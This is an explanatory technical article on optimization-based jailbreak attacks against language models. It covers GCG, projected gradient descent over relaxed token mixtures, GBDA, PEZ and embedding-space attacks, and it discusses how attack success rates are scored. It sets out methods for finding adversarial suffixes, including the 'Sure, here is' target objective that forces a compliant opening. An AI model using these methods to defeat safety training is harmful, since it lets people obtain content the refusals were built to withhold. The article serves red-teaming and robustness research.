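# Projected Gradient Descent Attacks on Language Models in Relaxed One-Hot Token Space

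## Finding jailbreak prompts by optimization

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for finding inputs that make a neural network fail. It became the standard attack on image classifiers in the late 2010s. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models to find jailbreak prompts, which are texts that lead a safety-trained model to answer a request it should refuse. The established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), swaps one token of the prompt at a time and needs a great deal of computation. PGD instead represents every position as a weighted mixture of tokens during the search and pushes the mixtures back to real tokens. Geisler and colleagues reported results as good as GCG's with as little as a tenth of the computation, which would matter to anyone who has to test models at scale.

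### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. A model's vocabulary is the complete list of tokens available to it. Llama 2 and Vicuna, two open models that researchers often attacked in the early work, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens. Falcon, another open model, has about 65,000, and the tutorial *Chapter 3 · Embeddings* gives about 248,000 for the small Qwen3.5-0.8B. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, also call this left-to-right procedure causal or autoregressive language modeling.

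A token's one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and zeros everywhere else. The model's embedding matrix E has one row of learned numbers for each token, and multiplying the one-hot vector by E picks out that token's row, called its embedding. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens whose rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2). The third token has the one-hot vector (0, 0, 1), and (0, 0, 1) · E = (−1, 2). The later layers receive no other information about which token it was. Software often skips the multiplication and looks up the row directly, with the same result. But the multiplication also works for vectors that are not one-hot, and gradient-based attacks on text depend on this.

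### Refusals, jailbreaks and red-teaming

A language model trained only on internet text has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers therefore add safety training, which uses human or AI feedback and collections of harmful requests. According to *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), this often gives the model a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies harmful requests and declines them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. Early jailbreaks used social engineering. For example, users told ChatGPT that they were studying the harms of language models and needed examples of what a model should not say (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*).

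Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find such holes before release. Mazeika and colleagues point out that people working by hand cannot cover the range of prompts a widely used model will receive. Automated red-teaming uses a program to do the search. Mazeika and colleagues' benchmark, HarmBench, contains 510 harmful behaviors, and they used it to run 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. None of the attacks worked on every model, though every model was vulnerable to at least one. The prompts that a program finds can also be used to train the next version of the model, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) considers HarmBench especially valuable because of this link to training.

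How an attacker can search for jailbreak prompts depends on their access to the target model. Someone with no access can only try prompts that worked on another model, while someone with query access can send prompts and read the replies. A white-box attacker has the weights, which *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes as "complete knowledge of the model". GCG and PGD are both white-box attacks because computing their gradients requires the weights. A developer testing a model before release has this access, as does anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Geisler and colleagues argued that requiring the weights favors good uses, since their attack does not apply directly to closed assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because an attacker has the same access as the developer.

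### The search problem

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced GCG and formulated the problem the way most later work does. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, which was 20 tokens long in the paper's experiments. The search can choose any tokens for the suffix, even if they make no sense to a reader. The chat software then wraps the request and suffix in a template whose markers show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. The attacker cannot change these markers, so the suffix has to influence the reply despite the few tokens between them.

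The search needs a number to minimize, and harmfulness is hard to express as one because many different replies would count as harmful, and the model has to write each one out token by token before it can be checked. Zou and colleagues therefore target only the first few words. Their affirmative objective is to find the suffix that makes a compliant opening most probable, where the opening is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has begun to comply tends to continue, an effect that Carlini and colleagues had also seen with harmful openings. The restatement is included because a suffix could elicit "Sure" alone by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The objective is a proxy for harmfulness, and *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can produce the opening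 and then continue harmlessly.

Write $x$ for the whole prompt, suffix included, and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the opening. The loss is the negative logarithm of the opening's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y_1,\dots,y_H \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The sum on the right is the cross-entropy. Each term depends on the probability of one token of the opening, given the prompt and the opening's earlier tokens. Because the opening is fixed, a single pass through the model gives all the terms.

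Suppose the opening has four tokens, to which the model assigns the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9. Their product is 0.616, so the model would produce this opening about six times in ten. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.1054 + 0.2231 + 0.0513 + 0.1054 = 0.485, and $e^{-0.485}$ is again 0.616. If the model were more likely to refuse and assigned the first token a probability of only 0.001, with the other three unchanged, the probability of the opening would fall to 0.0007 and the loss would rise to 7.29, nearly all of it from the first token. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the opening. A program that averages the loss over the tokens would report 0.121 for the first case, and the reader would have to multiply that by four before converting it to the probability of the opening.

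An attacker cannot test every suffix, because 20 positions with 32,000 possible tokens at each give $32{,}000^{20}$ suffixes, or about $1.3 \times 10^{90}$. Changing just one token in a given suffix gives about 640,000 alternatives, and testing each takes another pass through a model with billions of parameters. Zou and colleagues considered even this too much computation, so they used the gradient to narrow down the candidates.

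### Why a discrete token has a gradient

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, showing how the loss would respond to a small change in that number. Although tokens are discrete, the loss has a gradient with respect to their one-hot vectors. The embedding matrix E can multiply (0.9, 0, 0.1) just as well as (1, 0, 0), and the later layers can process the resulting embedding. The loss is therefore a function on a continuous space that includes the one-hot vectors, and it has slopes at those points. Geisler and colleagues call this an implicit relaxation, because entries that were restricted to 0 or 1 can now take any value in between.

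Ebrahimi and colleagues used these slopes to choose character swaps that would fool a text classifier. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector at some position, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the loss by roughly $g_b - g_a$. In the three-token vocabulary above, suppose the prompt contains the first token, and the loss has slopes of 0.5 and −0.4 with respect to the two numbers of its embedding. Taking the dot product of each row of E with these slopes gives $g$ = (0.5, −0.4, −1.3), so switching to the second token would lower the loss by an estimated 0.9, and switching to the third by 1.8. One forward and one backward pass give these estimates for every token at every position. Combined with a search over several swaps, the method fooled a news classifier on more than 90 percent of texts while changing at most a tenth of the characters, even when success required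 the classifier to give the wrong answer with 90 percent confidence.

That classifier was tiny by present standards. The estimate also assumes that the loss changes linearly from the current point, but a swap jumps to another corner of the space, where the slope may be quite different. The swap that looks best can therefore raise the loss. GCG handles this by computing the actual loss for a batch of promising swaps and keeping the best, while PGD takes small steps through the space between the corners.

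### PGD on images, and why text resisted

For images, small steps come naturally. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied an attacker who may change each pixel by a limited amount and wants the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$ to be as high as possible. PGD repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

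Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. For example, if a pixel starts at brightness 0.50, with a limit of 0.03 and a step of 0.02, and its gradient stays positive, the first step brings it to 0.52 and the second to 0.54, which the projection sets back to 0.53. This attack adds the step to raise the loss, whereas a jailbreak search subtracts the gradient to lower the affirmative loss.

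Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses and no outliers. Based on this, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and proposed PGD as the standard test for defenses. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

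Pixels are discrete too, since images store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) treated pixels as continuous during their search and rounded at the end. Rounding weakened the attack slightly, and where that mattered, a short search over single-pixel changes always restored the attack. Rounding moves a pixel by at most half a brightness level, but a mixture of two tokens may not be near any real token, so rounding it can produce a very different input.

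In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that attacks on images succeeded far more often than attacks on text. They tested two text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, which could choose 30 tokens freely to make a model produce a toxic phrase. Against Vicuna, ARCA succeeded in at most 8 percent of cases and GBDA in 1 percent. They then used PGD to alter the input images of chat models that accept pictures, some built on Vicuna, and succeeded every time. They placed practically no limit on the changes to the image, though small changes were enough.

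Carlini and colleagues tested whether text attacks were failing because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. They built test cases on GPT-2, an older model, for which brute force had already found an input that worked. ARCA solved 11 percent of these and GBDA 3 percent. With ten times as many tokens to choose, they still solved only 31 and 10 percent. A failed text attack was therefore weak evidence that a model was safe, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimizer would break models that had resisted earlier attacks. A month later, Zou and colleagues supported this conjecture with GCG, which elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from Vicuna-7B.

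### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which it obtains a reply that counts as harmful. For $N$ requests, ASR is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is 1 if reply $i$ counts as harmful and 0 if it does not. Deciding $c_i$ is the difficult part. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to fulfill the request, so malicious code counts even if it would not run. By that standard, ASR measures whether the attack overcame the model's refusal, but it is a poor measure of how useful the reply would be to a criminal.

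Refusal matching is the scoring method that takes less compute. A program looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts every reply without one as a success. Geisler and colleagues scored their 2024 comparison of PGD with GCG this way. Harmless or irrelevant replies can also lack these phrases, so the program may count them as successes. When Mazeika and colleagues tested refusal matching on random harmless paragraphs, it classified only 28 percent of them correctly. They also found that the number of tokens the model may write can change the measured attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30 percent, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

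The alternative is a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply complies. Mazeika and colleagues had people label a set of replies, and their own judge agreed with those labels 93 percent of the time, against 70 percent for refusal matching. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges on 596 human-labeled replies, measuring precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful replies that are flagged). The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges had similar or better precision but much lower recall, from 0.65 down to 0.06. If 40 of 100 replies are harmful and these rates hold, the measured ASR would be about 47 percent with the classifier and about 3 percent with the chat model that had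 the lowest recall.

Replies to optimized prompts are even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and the Mila institute in Montreal, reports 6,642 human labels for replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the flag in only 1,437 cases. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The sample overstates the problem for replies in general because it leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. It also cannot show how many harmful replies the first judge missed. Still, a judge's false alarms can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a prompt, had the highest ASR as usually reported and the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

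## How greedy coordinate search works and what it costs

Most of GCG's method predates jailbreaking. Universal Adversarial Triggers (2019) followed Ebrahimi and colleagues' HotFlip and used the same gradient to find short token sequences that cause errors on many inputs. AutoPrompt (2020) used it to create prompts that get a particular answer from a language model.

### One step of the search

Zou and colleagues ran the search for 500 steps on a suffix of 20 tokens. Each step goes as follows:

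1. Compute the gradient. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes of the affirmative loss for all 640,000 single-token swaps.
2. Make a shortlist. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes. This leaves 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw candidates. Pick a position at random, pick one of its 256 tokens at random, and copy the current suffix with that one token changed. Repeat until there are 512 candidates.
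4. Test them. Run the model on all 512 candidates and compute the actual loss of each.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

GCG does not include the current suffix among its 512 candidates, so the loss goes up if all of them are worse. Geisler and colleagues point out that GCG's progress is unsteady for this reason.

The HarmBench version of GCG has two filters. One removes tokens with characters outside the basic English set. The other removes candidates whose text the tokenizer would split into different tokens. The second filter is needed because an attacker normally sends text, which the chat software turns into tokens again. If the search has chosen "ab" followed by "c", but the tokenizer splits "abc" into "a" and "bc", the model receives a prompt that the search never tested, which can also happen with PGD.

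AutoPrompt differs from GCG only in that it picks a single position first and tries the whole batch of candidates there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 candidates per step and asked for a suffix that makes the model write out one exact harmful sentence. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 88 percent of the sentences and AutoPrompt for 25 percent. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 57 and 3 percent. The gap was smaller when any compliant reply counted, at 99 against 95 percent on Vicuna and 56 against 45 percent on Llama 2. Most positions probably offer no good swap at a given step, so committing to one in advance often wastes the step.

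### Why the model has to test the candidates

Step 4 is necessary because the slopes give only a linear estimate. With $e$ for the embedding of the current token and $e_v$ for that of a possible replacement, the estimate is

$$\mathcal{L}(e_v) \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + \nabla_e \mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v - e)$$

which leaves out the curvature of the loss. The error from curvature grows with the square of the distance between the two embeddings, and tokens lie far apart.

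The three-token vocabulary from the previous section shows how the linear estimate can favor the wrong token. The current token has the embedding (1, 0), and the slopes are 0.5 and −0.4, so the estimate is that the second token would lower the loss by 0.9 and the third by 1.8. Suppose that curvature adds 0.3 times the squared distance. The second token, at (0, 1), has a squared distance of 2, so the loss changes by −0.9 + 0.6 = −0.3. The third, at (−1, 2), has a squared distance of 8, so the loss changes by −1.8 + 2.4 = +0.6. The third token therefore raises the loss, even though its estimated reduction was twice as large. Running the model on both candidates would reveal the error.

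Geisler and colleagues tested how much the gradient contributes by replacing the shortlist with uniformly random swaps on Llama 3 8B, using 50 HarmBench requests. They tried two rules for choosing the best candidate: the usual affirmative loss and REINFORCE, an objective that uses a judge model's verdict on the replies. Random swaps had the lowest attack success rate under both rules, so the gradient does help. But the rule mattered more, since random swaps with REINFORCE beat ordinary GCG by a large margin. With REINFORCE choosing the candidate, a shortlist from the ordinary affirmative gradient was good enough. Geisler and colleagues suspect that with 512 candidates, even a rough shortlist will contain a good one.

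### What a run costs

In *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024) measure computation in forward passes. They count a backward pass as one forward pass because the attack needs the gradient only for the input, not for the model's weights. A GCG step then takes 2 passes for the gradient and 512 for the candidates, so a full run of 500 steps takes 514 × 500 = 257,000 passes for a single request. This total is consistent with their estimate that their own attack, which needs at most 240,000 passes, uses 93 percent as much computation as GCG.

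Almost all of this is testing. The gradient accounts for 2 passes in 514, or 0.4 percent.

The gradient accounts for a larger share of the running time than of the passes. Geisler and colleagues timed GCG on an H100, a data-center GPU, while attacking Llama 3 8B with a 26-token opening as the target. Each step took about 1.3 seconds, with 0.1 spent on the gradient and 1.2 on the candidates. The candidates needed 256 times as many passes as the gradient but took only 12 times as long. A GPU can process many candidates in parallel, whereas a single prompt leaves much of it idle. The software also processed the text before the suffix only once, because it is the same for every candidate. Comparing attacks by forward passes can therefore give very different results from comparing them by running time, so a claim that one attack is more efficient than another has to specify which measure it uses.

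At 1.3 seconds a step, 500 steps take 650 seconds, or nearly 11 minutes per request. The 200 standard requests in HarmBench would take one H100 about 36 hours, and a developer would have to repeat this for every new version of the model.

Real runs can be shorter, because the search can stop as soon as it finds a suffix that works. When Hu and colleagues let GCG stop early on an A100, an older GPU, it took an average of 3.0 minutes per request for Vicuna-7B, 13.2 for Zephyr-7B and 20.6 for Llama 2 7B. GCG stopped early on 98 percent of the requests to Vicuna but only 53 percent of those to Llama 2. The search therefore takes longest on the models that are hardest to attack, where a tester also has the most reason to keep searching.

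### Faster versions of GCG

Researchers have since changed nearly every part of the step, so a comparison with the 2023 version can make a new attack look better than it is.

Probe sampling, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduces the computation needed to test candidates. A much smaller model scores all the candidates first, and the target model then tests only the most promising. The method chooses how many to pass on by scoring a few candidates with both models and checking how well the scores agree. Zhang and Wei's momentum method is meant to reduce the number of steps instead. It averages the current gradient with those of earlier steps, so that the shortlist depends less on the gradient at one point.

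Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with GCG in *TAO-Attack*. On Llama 2 7B, GCG succeeded on 54 percent of requests and the other two on 56 percent each. On Mistral 7B, GCG succeeded on 92 percent and the other two on 94 percent each. Both methods therefore roughly match GCG's success rate, and any advantage is mainly in speed.

The starting suffix can strongly affect how often the search succeeds. I-GCG, by Jia and colleagues, can change several tokens in one step and starts each search from a suffix that already worked on an easier request. Xu and colleagues measured a 100 percent success rate for it on Llama 2. The rate fell to 68 percent when they started every search from the same fixed suffix, even with up to 1,000 steps per request.

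Xu and colleagues' method, TAO, changes how swaps are shortlisted. GCG's estimate multiplies how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction by how far it moves the embedding, so a long swap in a poor direction can outrank a short one in a good direction. With the slopes from the example above, the downhill direction is (−0.5, 0.4). A swap that moves the embedding by (−1, 0.8) follows that direction exactly and has an estimated gain of 0.82. A swap that moves it by (−3, −1) is 57 degrees away from that direction but has an estimated gain of 1.1. The second estimate is also less reliable because the swap moves the embedding much farther. TAO first keeps the swaps with the best direction, then favors those with the larger estimated gain.

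This change raised the success rate from 55 to 65 percent and cut the average number of steps from 702 to 620. The full TAO method reached 100 percent with an average of 243 steps, but most of that improvement comes from a new loss that penalizes refusals after the compliant opening. The new loss makes each step up to 25 percent slower than I-GCG's, but the attack still takes less time overall because it needs fewer steps.

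In May 2026, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues at Spotify tried to avoid the backward pass in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the gradient from a middle layer's activations during the forward pass. GCG then uses the predicted gradient for its shortlist and tests the candidates as usual. On HarmBench, the success rate for Qwen2.5-3B was 50.9 percent with predicted gradients and 49.4 percent with exact ones. For Llama 2 7B, the rates were 19.4 and 17.2 percent. Both differences are well within the margin of error. The rough gradient worked as well as the exact one, which agrees with Geisler and colleagues' finding about the shortlist.

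Ciosek and colleagues also report 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second, which is harder to reconcile with the H100 timings. If the gradient takes 0.1 of 1.3 seconds, removing it makes a step only 8 percent faster. For its removal to double the speed, the gradient must have taken at least half of each step. Their runs had only 25 steps, and their throughput figures imply that a step of ordinary GCG on Llama 2 took roughly 0.4 seconds on an A100, less than a third of what Geisler and colleagues measured on a faster GPU. They probably tested fewer candidates per step, and their target opening was shorter. With the standard 512 candidates, the gain would be small. The regression must also be refitted for each model and kind of prompt, for which they used 16,640 examples on HarmBench.

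In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept GCG's individual step but changed how the search divides its 500 steps. GCG follows a single suffix and keeps only the best candidate from each batch, although some of the discarded candidates might have led to better suffixes. Their method, BOSS, makes ten separate runs of 30 steps, then continues the four most promising results for 50 steps each, for the same total of 500. They used it to find one suffix for 20 training requests at once and tested that suffix on 200 requests. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate rose from 43.7 percent with GCG to 78.7 percent with BOSS, and they also report shorter running times.

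Breadth is only part of the explanation, because BOSS also has a new rule for choosing among suffixes, which gives extra weight to the requests with the highest loss. Xiao and colleagues got 55.0 percent success when they used this rule only to choose the four runs to continue and used the average loss for the final choice. They got 65.2 percent when they used the rule only for the final choice. As in Geisler and colleagues' experiment, success depended heavily on how the candidates were evaluated.

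### Larger models and stricter scoring

Zou and colleagues' main targets had 7 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The success rate fell from 62.6 percent on Qwen2.5-0.5B to 39.9 percent on Llama 3.2 1B and 4.0 percent on GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the drop to size, arguing that a larger model's loss has a more complicated shape and is harder to minimize.

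The three models also come from three developers, who trained them differently. GPT-OSS-20B, unlike the other two, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Tan and colleagues also ran a small search, with 100 candidates and 200 steps, which is about 8 percent of the standard computation. A model that needs a longer search would look safe under these conditions. Comparisons within one family of models avoid the first problem, and they show no consistent effect of size:

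| Model family | Smaller model | GCG success | Larger model | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 7B | 34.5% | 13B | 28.0% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 7B | 90.0% | 13B | 87.0% |
| Qwen chat | 7B | 79.5% | 14B | 83.5% |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2B | 57% | 7B | 63% |

The first three rows are HarmBench results that Hu and colleagues reproduce, and the last is from Geisler and colleagues. The models in each pair differ in size by a factor of two to four, while Tan and colleagues' models differ by a factor of 40, so size may still matter over a wider range. But Llama 2 and Vicuna differ far more at the same size than any pair within a family does. Vicuna's developers built it from Llama without comparable safety training, which suggests that training matters more than the number of parameters.

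Tan and colleagues also scored the two smaller models by refusal matching, and obtained 93.3 percent instead of 62.6 on Qwen and 68.7 instead of 39.9 on Llama. Refusal matching can also undercount successful attacks. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues' procedure, lists 29 stock phrases, including "illegal" and "OpenAI", so a reply that gives full instructions and adds that they are illegal counts as a refusal. On GPT-OSS-20B, refusal matching failed almost completely because the model's written-out reasoning rarely contains the stock phrases.

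Refusal matching seems to have inflated the original GCG results less. Hu and colleagues repeated the attack on a larger set of similar requests and scored it with the HarmBench classifier. It succeeded 99.4 percent of the time on Vicuna and 53.8 percent on Llama 2, close to the 99 and 56 percent that Zou and colleagues reported. But the search stopped as soon as the classifier labeled a reply a success, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is.

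## Treating a token as a mixture, and why early attempts failed

GCG computes a gradient for every position but changes only one token per step. Relaxed tokens let a search use the whole gradient in each step. Each position of the suffix holds a non-negative weight for every token in the vocabulary, and the weights sum to 1. These weight vectors form the probability simplex, whose corners are the one-hot vectors that represent real tokens.

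The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, write this for a weight vector $\pi$ as

$$e(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_j\, e(j)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $e(j)$ the embedding of token $j$. In the earlier three-token vocabulary, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 2), the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the embedding (0.3, 0.7), which belongs to no real token. One forward and one backward pass are enough to adjust the weights at every position, without the 512 test passes of a GCG step.

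### The relaxation gap

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, with embeddings −1 and +1, and the loss is the square of the embedding. Both tokens have a loss of 1. A mixture with weight $w$ on the second token has the embedding $2w - 1$ and the loss $(2w-1)^2$. If the search starts at $w = 0.9$, the relaxed loss is 0.64, and gradient descent lowers it to 0 by moving $w$ to 0.5. Discretizing the mixture to a single token still gives a loss of 1 at every step. The relaxation gap, the difference between the two losses, has grown from 0.36 to 1, and the attacker has no better token than at the start.

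A low relaxed loss therefore does not guarantee that any real text has a low loss. If even the best mixture has a high loss, every real token does too, because the simplex includes the real tokens as its corners. But a search may miss the best mixture, so a high loss at the end of a run does not prove that the model is safe.

If we add a third token with the embedding 0, it has the same loss of 0 as the half-and-half mixture of the other two, because the model receives the same embedding in both cases. The loss therefore does not steer the search toward the real token. Llama 2 7B turns 32,000 weights into an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so nearly every mixture shares its embedding with infinitely many others, and the loss does not favor the ones near a corner.

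When Hu and colleagues minimized the relaxed loss on real models and then took the token with the largest weight at each position, the loss rose sharply. The search had usually ended with the weight spread over many tokens rather than concentrated on one.

### Attacks that stay in embedding space

Someone who can feed embeddings directly into the model does not have to return to tokens at all. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, optimized the embeddings themselves with the update

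$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_e \mathcal{L}(e^t)\right)$$

The attack resembles PGD on images without the projection, because it sets no limit on how far an embedding may move. Against Llama 2 7B, it triggered a compliant opening on every request, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Without the sign function, it still worked but needed about ten times as many iterations.

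The group's follow-up, *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), tested an attack on four open models. The attack needed 9 iterations on average, or 18 passes, compared with 257,000 for a full GCG run. With one free embedding, it succeeded on 99.4 percent of requests for Vicuna and 100 percent for the other models. This measure is generous because it counts a request as a success if any reply during the optimization complied. In one comparison, counting this way raised the rate from 68.5 to 100 percent.

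These attacks are easier because a free embedding can lie anywhere, while a mixture always lies between real embeddings. If the loss in the two-token example were $(z-3)^2$ for an embedding $z$, the best token would be +1, with a loss of 4. No mixture could do better, but a free embedding could reach a loss of 0 at $z = 3$.

Embedding attacks require direct access to the model, because chat services accept text, not vectors. An embedding optimized for one model also does not transfer to a model with a different embedding space. Anyone with the weights could instead fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. Schwinn and colleagues compared the two methods on requests that neither had used for optimization. Fine-tuning succeeded on 88.8 percent after 50 iterations. A single set of embeddings, optimized for many requests at once, reached the same rate after 30 iterations and 93.6 percent after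 90, using a quarter of the memory.

Embedding attacks can also show a developer what information a model retains. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It answered 3.6 percent of their questions correctly when asked normally and up to 30.9 percent under attack, close to the original model's 34.5 percent. The attacked model had several tries at each question, which inflates its score somewhat, but it had evidently retained much of the information.

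An attack that succeeds in embedding space may not yield a text jailbreak. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) successfully attacked four models by adjusting the embeddings of the request's own tokens, with a penalty for moving far from the originals. But when they rounded the adjusted embeddings to the nearest tokens, they got back the original harmful request, word for word, on every model, and safety training had taught the models to refuse such requests.

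### GBDA: sampling tokens that are nearly real

Guo and colleagues wanted to produce actual text, so their method, GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), searches for a probability distribution over token sequences instead of a single sequence. Ideally it would minimize the average loss of sequences drawn from that distribution. In the example with the squared loss, this average is 1 whatever the weights are, because every draw is a real token with a loss of 1, so the half-and-half mixture no longer looks better than a real token. But as the weights change, a draw jumps from one token to another, so samp
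ling doesn't provide a usable gradient.

GBDA therefore replaces each draw with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. The search stores a score $\Theta_{i,j}$ for every token $j$ at every position $i$, and computes the weights of a sample as

$$\tilde{\pi}_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\right)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V}\exp\left((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\right)}$$

Here each $g_{i,j}$ is fresh noise from the Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is the temperature. Exponentiating scores and dividing by the total is called a softmax. With no noise and $T = 1$, the formula gives the probabilities of the underlying distribution.

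Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so that each has a probability of one half, and the noise favors token A by 1. At a temperature of 1, the sample has weights of 0.73 on A and 0.27 on B. At 0.1, the weight on A is 0.99995, which is almost one-hot. On the next draw, the noise may favor B just as strongly. Lowering the temperature brings each sample closer to one-hot, but the underlying probabilities stay at one half. Geisler and colleagues point out that nothing in the Gumbel-softmax itself pushes the underlying distribution toward a single token.

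That matters when the tokens of a suffix work only in combination. If each of 20 positions gives its best token a probability of 0.9, a draw contains all 20 best tokens only 12 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.5, this happens about once in a million draws.

Lowering the temperature also weakens the gradient. In the example, A's weight is over 400 times less sensitive to its score at a temperature of 0.1 than at 1. At high temperatures the gradient is usable, but the samples are true mixtures and the relaxation gap returns.

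Guo and colleagues acknowledged that samples can fail even after a successful optimization, so they drew up to 100 and stopped at the first one that fooled the model. This was enough for text classifiers. GBDA cut the accuracy of the language model BERT on news articles from 95.1 to 2.5 percent, and it brought accuracy below 10 percent for most of the other models and tasks. But fooling a classifier is easier than jailbreaking a language model. The attack on a classifier starts from an ordinary text, often changes only a few words, and succeeds as soon as the classifier prefers any wrong label. A jailbreak suffix has to make one particular opening of the response likely in a model trained to avoid it.

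### PEZ: rounding before every gradient

PEZ, which Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, never gives the model a mixture. It keeps a continuous embedding for each position and repeats three steps:

1. Round each continuous embedding to the nearest token embedding.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the rounded embeddings.
3. Apply that gradient to the continuous embeddings.

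Some earlier methods also rounded at every step but then continued from the rounded point, which can stop progress. Suppose two tokens have embeddings 0 and 1, and the embedding being optimized starts at 0 and moves 0.2 toward 1 with each gradient step. Rounding returns it to 0 every time. PEZ keeps the unrounded value, which reaches 0.6 after three steps and then rounds to 1. Wen and colleagues took this idea from the training of neural networks with binary weights. They also cite earlier work in which a prompt that worked well as free embeddings performed much worse after being rounded only once, at the end.

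They designed PEZ for ordinary prompts, such as short texts that make an image generator reproduce a given picture. On one set of images, its 8-token prompts scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals, compared with 0.707 for a specialized tool that used about 77 tokens and a large bank of ready-made phrases.

PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest real token but uses it to update a continuous embedding. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) notes that the continuous embeddings may drift away from the real tokens. In the earlier example with tokens at −1 and +1 and the squared loss, suppose the search starts at +1 with a step size of 0.3. The slope there is 2, so the continuous embedding moves to 0.4 and then to −0.2. The nearest token is now −1, where the slope is −2, so the next step returns the embedding to 0.4. The search switches between the two tokens forever because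 the steps from both move the embedding toward the midpoint, where there is no token. GCG would have tested both tokens and shown that their losses are equal.

Neither GBDA nor PEZ could reliably jailbreak safety-trained models. When Zou and colleagues tried to make models output exact harmful sentences, neither method succeeded once, and PEZ's loss on Llama 2 7B was 4.5, against 0.3 for GCG. The comparison was not quite fair, because GBDA and PEZ optimized 16 suffixes for 500 steps, which takes about 16,000 passes, or 6 percent of what GCG used. Still, more computation would probably not have been enough for GBDA, since it also did far worse than PGD when Geisler and colleagues gave both the same time.

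### Does the softmax get the search stuck?

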